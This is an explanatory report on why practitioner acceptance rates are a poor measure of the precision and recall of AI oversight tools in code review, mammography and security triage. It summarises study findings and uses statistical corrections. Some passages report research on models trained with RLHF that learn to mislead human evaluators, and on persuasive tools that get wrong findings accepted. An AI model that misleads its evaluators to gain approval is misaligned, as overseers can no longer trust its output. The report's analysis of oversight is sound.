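# Practitioner acceptance rates as a measure of the accuracy of AI oversight tools

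## Acceptance rates, precision and recall

An AI oversight tool checks work or data and passes its findings to a human expert, who decides what to do about them. A finding is a claim that something is wrong, such as a comment on a line of code, a mark on a mammogram or a verdict that a security alert points to a real attack. Companies that build these tools often publish an acceptance rate, which is the share of findings that experts act on, approve or at least do not reject. Readers tend to treat this rate as a measure of accuracy.

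Some coverage of Code Review, a service that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2026, treated the share of findings that engineers marked incorrect as a false-positive rate. The service uses several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues read before anyone merges it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that the company's own engineers largely agreed with the tool and had marked less than 1% of its findings incorrect. A day later, Dominguez's newsletter article *Anthropic Just Shipped the Code Reviewer That Catches What Humans Miss* (2026) said that "Less than 1% are false positives." AI Insight Log put a "<1% False-Positive Rate" in the headline of *Claude's New Code Review Feature Uses Multiple AI Agents*, and Geeky Gadgets took the figure to show "a high level of precision". InfoQ's *Anthropic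 Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* was more careful, reporting only that engineers had marked few findings incorrect.

The share of findings that engineers mark incorrect can be smaller than the share that are incorrect. To mark a finding incorrect, an engineer has to read it, check it against the code, conclude that it is wrong and record that. A wrong finding goes uncounted if any of those steps doesn't happen. The engineer might never open it, might read it and merge the pull request without acting on it, or might make the suggested change because it looks harmless and takes less time than checking. Code Review produces an average of 7.5 findings on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, so there can be a fair amount to check.

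Anthropic did not say how its engineers recorded their verdicts, or whether the total included findings that nobody read. Its product documentation, *Code Review*, says that customers can rate each comment with a thumbs-up button if the finding is useful or a thumbs-down button if it is "wrong or noisy". Clicking is optional, and findings never block a merge, so engineers can simply ignore them. If the internal figure came from similar buttons, every finding without a click counted in the tool's favour. Code Review's findings may well be very accurate, since the system tests each candidate bug against the code's behaviour before posting it, but the 1% figure is not enough to establish this.

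Findings that get no response can far outnumber those that do, so the measured rate depends heavily on whether they are counted. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google platform that posted the results of conventional, rule-based program analysis into code review. On an average day it generated about 93,000 findings, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them and "Not useful" on 48. Dividing 48 by 93,000 gives an objection rate of 0.05%. Google divided by the clicks alone and got about 5%. Neither number is an error rate. Most of the findings fell on lines that the code's author had not changed, so the review page did not show them. Google could not measure how many of the others anyone looked at.

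### The people who judge the findings

In code review, the practitioner is the programmer who wrote the change or the colleague reviewing it. In breast screening, it is a radiologist, who reads the mammogram and decides whether the patient needs more tests. In security alert triage, it is an analyst, who closes most alerts as harmless and escalates the rest for investigation.

All three have more material than they can study closely. Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were only being skimmed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) made the same case for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, because AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. This shortage of attention is the reason for having the tool, but it is also a reason to doubt that practitioners look carefully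 at each of the tool's findings.

The fields differ in how soon anyone learns the correct answer. A biopsy can show within weeks whether a suspicious scan was a sign of disease. A bug may surface in a test, in production a year later, or never. An analyst who closes an alert on a stealthy intrusion may never learn that the alert was correct.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, and 50 of them show a real problem. The tool flags 80.

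| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 40 true positives | 40 false positives | 80 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 false negatives | 910 true negatives | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of findings that are correct, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. In medicine, precision is called "positive predictive value" and recall is called "sensitivity".

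Radiology papers also use "recall" to mean inviting a patient back for further tests after screening. A high "recall rate" then means that many patients had to return, which is usually unwelcome. In this report, recall always means the share of real problems found, and patients who return for tests are "called back".

"False-positive rate" is another ambiguous term. In statistics it normally means the share of problem-free cases that a tool flags, which is 40 of 950, or about 4%, in the table. The write-ups of Code Review used it for the share of findings that are wrong, which is 50% in the table. The same tool can look excellent or mediocre depending on which definition a reader assumes. The statistical version is hard to compute for code review because there is no natural way to count the places in a program where a bug could have been but wasn't.

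Precision depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have a real problem, which is 5% in the table. If only 5 of 1,000 scans showed a problem, the same tool would find 4 of them and still flag about 42 of the 995 healthy scans. Recall would stay at 80%, but precision would drop from 50% to about 9%. A precision figure from one hospital or codebase therefore may not apply to another.

Filling in such a table requires a reference standard, an independent method for deciding whether each finding is true. This can be a biopsy, a test that fails when the bug is present, or the judgment of experts who do not know what the tool flagged. Independence matters because if the practitioner's acceptance counts as proof that a finding was right, precision and acceptance become the same number by definition. A subtler problem is verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases, usually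 the accepted ones, are checked against the reference standard, as when patients who are not called back do not get biopsies.

Developers can usually trade precision against recall. Trębacz and colleagues could use written guidelines to make OpenAI's reviewer report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. They gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, reasoning that a comment is worth posting only if the expected benefit of a correct one outweighs the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. A reviewer tuned this way should please its users, and its acceptance rate will probably rise. But users can only accept or reject findings, and the 10 false negatives in the table produced none, so a tool that missed 40 problems could have the same acceptance rate as one that missed no problems.

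### What gets counted as acceptance

The loosest measure is the absence of an objection, as in Anthropic's figure. It leaves out whether anyone looked.

A positive reaction is better evidence that somebody read the finding, but it comes only from people who chose to react. Augment Code, which sells an AI reviewer, reports both the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and the share of all comments that developers addressed. The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues followed five rules in an automated reviewer at Amazon in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. The rules produced 10,010 recommendations, which received 1,053 positive and 388 negative written responses. The negative responses make up 27% of the feedback but equal less than 4% of the number of recommendations.

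Many companies count code changes instead. This at least records that somebody did something, but it counts silence against the tool, whereas the write-ups of Anthropic's figure counted it in favour. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao wrote for the software company Cursor that by the time of the merge, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs its reviewer flagged, "indicating the rest were false positives". If engineers fix 28 of the 80 findings in the table, object to one and leave 51 alone, acceptance is 99% when silence counts as acceptance and 35% when only fixes count, while precision is 50% in both cases.

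Cursor's reading is too harsh, because people leave correct findings alone for various reasons. In one week in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a bug-finding program. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that many of the warnings were real bugs that did not matter enough to fix. Other findings are hard to fix. Luo and colleagues point out that deleting a password from source code is easy, whereas replacing a weak encryption algorithm can break another system that expects the old one. Atlassian notes in *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* that comments on design are less likely to lead to a change within the same pull request, because they need wider changes or more discussion. Acceptance rates that only count changes made before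 the merge therefore miss fixes made later.

A code change does not prove that the finding was right or that the change repaired anything. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a comment thread and repairing the fault, which dashboards tend to conflate. In his example, a reviewer complains that a function accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. Someone reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated but changes nothing else. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Alenezi tested a simple rule on artificial revision histories, treating a comment as resolved once its lines had changed. In 73% of the checks where the fault was still present, the rule marked it as fixed. He built the histories to contain such cases, so the percentage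 does not estimate how often this happens on real platforms.

In radiology, the usual sign of acceptance is that the radiologist calls the patient back. This shows that the radiologist also found the scan suspicious, but not what further tests revealed, and most patients called back after breast screening turn out not to have cancer. In security, the equivalent is escalation. An analyst may escalate because the evidence is strong or because policy requires it for certain machines, and the count doesn't include what investigators later found.

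### Why people accept wrong findings and ignore right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence. A radiologist might call a patient back because a tool marked a scan that the radiologist would otherwise have passed as normal. Conversely, a code reviewer might overlook a bug because the tool raised no comment, and Trębacz and colleagues warn of teams that treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The first kind of mistake inflates the acceptance rate, but the second does not affect it because there is no comment to accept or reject.

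Rubber-stamping, or accepting findings without checking them, can be described more exactly with two probabilities. True-finding acceptance, *s*, is the probability that a practitioner accepts a correct finding, and false-finding acceptance, *f*, is the probability that they accept a wrong one. A careful expert has a high *s* and a low *f*. For someone who rubber-stamps findings, *s* and *f* are nearly equal, so the acceptance rate provides almost no information about which findings were right.

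Alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response caused by many alerts that are mostly unimportant, tends to lower acceptance rates. An analyst at the end of a long queue may close an alert about a real attack along with the unimportant ones, so a low acceptance rate can reflect the length of the queue as much as the quality of the latest findings.

### The case for counting acceptance anyway

Companies have good practical reasons to use acceptance rates. Luo and colleagues say that measuring precision and recall is infeasible on industrial code because no one has the ground truth, a reliable record of which problems are really there. Acceptance data takes almost no extra effort to collect, since people produce it in their normal work. It also comes from the code that the tool actually has to review, which may be quite different from the code in a benchmark.

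Acceptance data also arrives continuously, so it can reveal problems that an annual accuracy study could easily miss. At Google, an analyzer on Tricorder went on probation if "Not useful" clicks reached 10% of the clicks that counted, and above 25% the team might switch it off. In 2014 the "Not useful" rate for an analyzer that checked documentation comments jumped in week 24. Its developer used the click logs and bug reports to trace the jump to a new bug, and released a fix in week 33.

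Practitioners also have context that the tool lacks. One of the Amazon rules flagged programs that open files without closing them. Leaving a file open is never correct, but a developer who knows that the code runs for a few seconds as part of a test can sensibly ignore the warning. Google accounts for this by calling a finding an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the finding was correct. That may be the right thing to measure when deciding whether people should use a tool in their daily work.

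It measures usefulness, though, and users can be mistaken about the facts. About once a week, Google's Tricorder team received a "Not useful" report from a user who claimed that a particular check had miscounted the arguments to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time. The users had misunderstood what the function accepted, and the reports stopped once the team reworded the message. The team assessed correctness separately, by running an analyzer on existing code before releasing it and checking a statistical sample of the results by hand.

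## What an acceptance rate can reveal mathematically

### From acceptance to precision

An acceptance rate depends on both the tool's accuracy and the practitioners' judgment. Let *P* be the tool's precision. A share *P* of its findings are correct, and practitioners accept each of these with probability *s*, the true-finding acceptance. The remaining share, 1 − *P*, are wrong, and practitioners accept each of these with probability *f*, the false-finding acceptance. Adding the two groups together gives the acceptance rate, *A*:

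*A* = *sP* + *f*(1 − *P*)

Solving for the precision gives:

*P* = (*A* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This works for any definition of acceptance, including a code change, a thumbs-up or the lack of an objection, as long as *s* and *f* use the same definition as *A*.

Epidemiologists call the formula for *P* the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and derived the correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) derives it as above, where *P* is the prevalence of the disease, *s* is the probability that a sick person tests positive, and *f* is the probability that a healthy person does. For an oversight tool, each finding takes the place of a patient, and the practitioner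 is an imperfect test of whether the finding is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the correction for AI models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose practitioners accept 800 of a tool's 1,000 findings. The table gives two of the many ways this could happen.

| | Stricter reviewers | More lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True-finding acceptance (*s*) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
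| False-finding acceptance (*f*) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Correct findings accepted | 765 of 900 | 380 of 400 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 35 of 100 | 420 of 600 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |

The lenient reviewers accept more wrong findings than correct ones. Someone who knows only that the acceptance rate is 80% can't tell whether the tool is right 90% or 40% of the time.

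Even rough knowledge of *f* would narrow the range of possible precision. If a developer could show that engineers accept at most 35% of wrong findings, an acceptance rate of 80% would imply a precision of at least 69%, whatever the value of *s*.

The acceptance rate equals the precision if practitioners make no mistakes, or if they reject as many correct findings as they accept wrong ones. Errors partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend items from a catalogue. The audit's AI judge made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. Evaluators cannot assume that errors will cancel without checking the individual verdicts.

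In some settings, an item is correct by definition if the expert accepts it. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study AI agents that select items for a human assessor, and they count an item as relevant if the assessor would accept it. The acceptance rate is then the precision. This definition makes sense for tasks like choosing conference papers, where the agents are trying to predict the expert's opinion. It makes less sense for finding bugs or tumours, which are there or not whatever the expert decides.

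The same algebra applies to low objection rates, such as Anthropic's report that its engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings incorrect. Suppose the figure is exactly 1% and engineers never object to correct findings. Then 2% of the findings are wrong if engineers object to half of the wrong ones, 20% if they object to one in 20, and 50% if they object to one in 50. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure, so when it reported zero defects, there could still have been any number of them.

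### Rubber-stamping and sampling error

When practitioners accept findings without reading them, *s* equals *f* and the formula for precision divides by zero. If they accept 80% of findings this way, the acceptance rate will be 80% whether the tool is always right or always wrong, so collecting more of their verdicts doesn't help measure its precision.

If *s* and *f* are close but not equal, the estimate of precision is very uncertain, because the formula divides any error in *A* by the gap between them. With 1,000 findings and an acceptance rate of 80%, the margin of error for the acceptance rate is about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin for precision is then 5 points if the gap is 0.5, 10 points if it is 0.25, and 50 points if it is 0.05. Halving the gap quadruples the number of findings needed for the same margin. Small gaps occur in practice. In *Can AI Explanations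 Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, a gap of 0.14.

The gap between *s* and *f* also depends on what counts as acceptance. In the earlier example, 40 of the 80 findings were correct, and engineers fixed 28, objected to one and left 51 alone. Suppose that 26 of the fixes responded to correct findings and that the objection was to a wrong one. Counting only fixes as acceptance gives *s* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.05, while counting everything except objections gives *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.975. Both pairs lead to the right precision, 50%, but an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate would move the estimate by less than 2 points under the first method and by 40 points under the second.

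All these margins assume that *s* and *f* are known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from cases with known answers, which adds error. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an East African health survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's mistakes reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's error rates included only 32 uninfected people.

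It may be easier to measure precision directly. Suppose a developer has the lenient reviewers in the table judge 100 findings known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong, to estimate *s* and *f*. Applying the correction to the 80% acceptance rate would give a precision of 40%, plus or minus about 25 points. If the developer instead checked a random sample of 200 findings and counted the correct ones, the margin would be about 7 points, and the acceptance rate would not be needed.

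The correction therefore saves work mainly when developers can reuse *s* and *f*, for instance on later findings or other tools, which requires both probabilities to stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI classifier's error rates on 164 pairs drawn from peer reviews and used them to correct the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. Poor estimates sometimes produce impossible results, which makes them easy to spot. The true acceptance rate always lies between *f* and *s*, so an estimate of *f* above the observed rate gives a negative precision. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because only three labels were available for estimating one of the judge's error rates.

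### Whether acceptance rates can rank tools

Even when acceptance rates can't be used to estimate precision, they rank two tools correctly if *s* and *f* are the same for both and *s* is larger than *f*. A ranking is often all that a buyer needs. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, a tool with 80% precision has an acceptance rate of 80%, and a tool with 60% precision has a rate of 70%. The order is right, although the gap in acceptance rates is only half the gap in precision.

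The weaker tool can have the higher acceptance rate if it is more persuasive. Suppose it writes confident, detailed explanations, so practitioners accept 95% of its correct findings and 70% of its wrong ones. Its acceptance rate is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 85%, which is higher than the better tool's. Most of the increase comes from practitioners accepting more wrong findings. Even if *s* had stayed at 0.9, the weaker tool would have had the higher rate with any *f* above 0.65.

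Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with AI judges in place of human practitioners. Two judges graded the answers that the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to biology questions with an answer key. By that key, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. One reason was that both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. For one judge, the gap between *s* and *f* was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

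Correcting the verdicts with a single pair of error rates for both models made the result worse. Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and the confidence intervals ruled out a tie. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the estimate for the first judge was close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. An alternative method that relies more on the human-labelled answers performed better. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

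A fairer comparison would have the same people judge both tools' findings in the same format, without knowing which tool produced them. This removes differences in the users and the interface, but one tool's mistakes may still be harder to recognise than the other's. When two companies publish acceptance rates, the users, the codebases and the definition of acceptance usually differ too.

### Trends over time

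Comparing a tool with its own past raises the same problem, because practitioners' habits change. Suppose precision falls from 80% to 70% while practitioners come to trust the tool, so that *s* rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and *f* from 0.4 to 0.7. The acceptance rate rises from 80% to 87.5%. Acceptance can also fall because practitioners get better at their job, making the tool look less accurate. If precision stays at 70% and *s* at 0.9, but practitioners learn to spot more of the wrong findings and *f* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, acceptance falls from 75% to 66%.

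Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave participants AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always appropriate, so *P* was 1 and the acceptance rate was *s*. Nobody told the participants whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts still accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, a trend that precision could not have caused. The decline was smaller in a group whose AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions. A developer who makes a tool give advice less often could therefore see acceptance rise among experienced users without any improvement in precision, although abstention tended to have the opposite effect on participants who rated their own expertise low.

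Developers can also raise *f* by accident when they train a model to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used training signals that imitated human judgments. In their programming task, human approval rose by 14 points while correctness barely changed, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because users' habits rarely change that quickly. The one-week jump in "Not useful" clicks at Google therefore pointed to a fault in the analyzer. But a change in wording can also have a quick effect. When Google's team reworded the message of its text-formatting check, *s* rose and precision stayed the same.

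### Why recall can't be derived

Suppose a tool posts 80 findings, of which 40 are correct. Its recall is 40% if the code contains 100 defects, but 10% if the code contains 400. Practitioners see the same 80 findings in either case and have no reason to respond differently, so the acceptance data are identical. The developer therefore cannot calculate recall from these data, even knowing *s*, *f* and *P* exactly, because all three describe only the findings that the tool posted.

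The total number of cases does set a lower limit on recall. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the nominated papers. The experts haven't read the other 800. If none of those are acceptable, recall is 100%, and if all 800 are, it is 13%. Code review has no such limit, since the number of places where a defect could be isn't fixed.

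Running several tools separately can provide an upper limit on recall. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, Chang and Zhang have 30 that only the first reviewer nominated, 30 that only the second nominated and 6 that both did. The first reviewer therefore missed five of the second's papers for every one that it also nominated. If it missed papers at the same rate among those that the second overlooked, the 30 that only the first nominated would imply 150 acceptable papers that nobody nominated. The reviewers' combined recall would then be 120 of 270, or 44%.

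Papers that one reviewer recognises are often easier for the others to recognise too. If that is true here, at least 150 papers were missed and recall is at most 44%. The calculation can fail if the reviewers specialise in different subjects, because they would then normally recognise few of the same papers. It also can't show that recall is high, since papers that none of the reviewers can recognise don't affect the overlap. To find out how many of those there are, someone has to judge papers that the tools did not nominate.

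### Verification bias

Many studies apply a reference standard to only some of their cases. *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) sets out a correction for the resulting verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with 500 imaginary patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease.

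Counting only the patients who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent a group of 400, so if 5 of them had the disease, we would expect about 50 cases in the whole group. Likewise, if 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, we would expect about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. The corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%.

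This correction depends on very few patients. If one of the 40 patients had the disease instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and if none did, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%. They suspect that no statistical method can make up for having found no missed cases.

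This kind of selective checking does not always bias precision, which is 67% in the example with or without the correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that precision stays unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test's result. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, precision can be biased too.

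Practitioners nearly always consider other information when they accept a finding. Suppose half of a security tool's alerts are correct, and analysts escalate 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If investigators look only at escalated alerts, they will find that 90% are real attacks. That figure reflects the analysts' filtering as well as the tool's own precision, which is 50%. The Begg–Greenes method can correct for this only if investigators also check some of the rejected alerts.

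Using a weaker check for the remaining cases causes a related problem. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were due to have an X-ray, while most of those who passed had only a follow-up phone call. Some who passed had X-rays anyway, and a correction based on these showed that a pass was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% needed to rule out fractures.

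### When the tool influences the reference standard

The people who create a reference standard may see the tool's output before giving their own opinion, in which case their labels partly reflect whether they accept that output. If they accept correct findings with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the "precision" they measure is *sP* + *f*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the tool's true precision. This is the equation for an acceptance rate. They may also overlook problems that the tool missed, which makes its recall look better.

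*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's judgments. Its 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, and only some of them saw an AI model's suggested themes. Those who did often adopted them, and the AI scored significantly higher against their labels than against the other annotators' labels. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar pattern among experts, whose agreement with an AI averaged 44% when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its suggestions. Assigning themes is subjective, so some of the AI's suggestions may have been reasonable alternatives that the annotators hadn't considered. The effect could be smaller for more objective questions, such as whether a bug crashes the program.

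### Shared blind spots

Hiding the tool's output from the experts prevents this influence, but they may still make the same mistakes as the tool. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example in which a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and an AI model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Errors can overlap because some cases are hard for everyone, and because a model trained on medical text may pick up the habits that mislead doctors. Independent development doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The paper cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

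Practitioners' overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well they catch a tool's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people who decided by vote got 62.5% of the questions right without assistance, but only 37% of those that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong. The latter figure was 21% for groups that first saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers, although this comparison was observational.

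Shared errors can make the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate because *f* is an average over different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a tool posts 60 correct findings and 40 wrong ones. Half of the wrong findings are obvious mistakes, which reviewers accept 10% of the time. The other half also fool the reviewers, who accept them 90% of the time, so *f* is 0.5. The developer then removes all the obvious mistakes, leaving 60 correct findings and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 75%. If reviewers also accept 90% of the correct findings, the acceptance rate is 90%. Applying the correction with *s* = 0.9 and the old *f* of 0.5 gives a precision of 100%.

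The update did improve the tool, since its precision had been 60%. But reviewers can't see the mistakes that remain, so the correction counts them as correct findings. Amoei and colleagues call it "complementarity drift" when a model gets better on average while its remaining errors become more like those of its users.

Estimates of recall have a similar weakness. Suppose a program has 100 defects, of which a tool finds 40 and an expert, working separately, finds 50. If both find 35 of the same defects, the tool's recall appears to be 35 out of 50, or 70%, when it is actually 40%. The expert's list is a biased sample because it contains mostly defects that are easy to find.

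Adding a second AI model as a checker may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than by chance, especially if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In more recent data from Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two AI models and 0.41 for a model and a human group, so people were the more independent check. Chang and Zhang prove that if all agents rely on the same flawed representation of the cases, no amount of data on how often they agree can distinguish a correct consensus from a shared mistake.

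Showing that a tool and its users make independent errors requires a large study with a separate reference standard. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

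## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

Researchers can measure *s* and *f* by giving experts advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and counting how often the experts follow it. Many of these experiments use mammograms, because biopsies and later scans usually show which patients had cancer.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means normal and 5 means cancer is very likely. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions, which served as training, were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

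| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Highest possible *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The first column of percentages gives *s* directly, because a radiologist who rates a scan correctly after a correct suggestion has agreed with the suggestion. The second column, the share of wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion, gives only an upper limit on *f*, because some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong category from the one suggested. For the inexperienced radiologists, this limit is slightly above *s*, so they may have accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often. For the very experienced ones, *s* was at least 28 percentage points higher than *f*.

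Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. These scores aren't percentages, so they can't replace the upper limits in the table, but they suggest that inexperienced radiologists were copying the suggestions and not just making more mistakes of their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, excluded other mistakes by counting automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the wrong suggestion.

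The experiment cannot show how much of the agreement the AI caused. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared the results with unaided reading, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans without the AI. The cause of the agreement does not affect the acceptance equation, because *f* includes mistakes the expert would have made alone, but it matters to anyone trying to reduce *f*.

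A related experiment gives a better estimate of *f*. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists rate each breast in 15 mammograms. Of the 30 AI suggestions, four were too high and four were too low. Radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When the suggestion was too low, their rating was also too low in 73% of cases, and when it was too high, theirs was too high in 58%. On average, they erred in the same direction as a wrong suggestion about 65% of the time, which accounts for roughly nine in ten of their wrong ratings after wrong suggestions. This may slightly overstate *f*, because two ratings can both be too high without being the same.

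With *s* at 78% and *f* at 65%, radiologists would have accepted 78% of the suggestions if every one had been right and 65% if every one had been wrong. Because that range is only 13 points, the acceptance rate is a weak measure of accuracy. In this case, 73% of the suggestions were right and the acceptance rate would be about 75%, but the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence.

When the radiologists disagreed with the AI's suggestion, their own rating was wrong 70% of the time, so the suggestions they rejected would also have been a poor guide to the AI's mistakes.

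Yes-or-no questions make *f* easier to measure, because anyone who answers wrongly after wrong advice must have agreed with it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. The AI was a real model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Participants answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis.

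In their final answers, participants agreed with about 63% of the AI's correct diagnoses and 43% of its wrong ones. Their initial answers had already matched 49% of the correct diagnoses and 38% of the wrong ones, so most of *f* came from mistakes people made before they saw any advice. The comparison is rough because the initial figures count single images and the final ones count whole examinations. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for qualified radiographers.

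### Explanations and warnings

If practitioners accept wrong findings because they can't see the reasons for them, an explanation might lower *f*. To test this, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned some radiologists to see the AI's suggestion alone, some to see it with a heatmap, and some to see it with a heatmap and a chart of the features behind it. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the chart would help someone who studied it.

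The same researchers showed other radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos made no significant difference either, even though the one about weaknesses warned of the kind of failure that followed. A review for ultrasound practitioners, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

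A more recent study found a large benefit from heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. When radiologists saw the altered rating before making a decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

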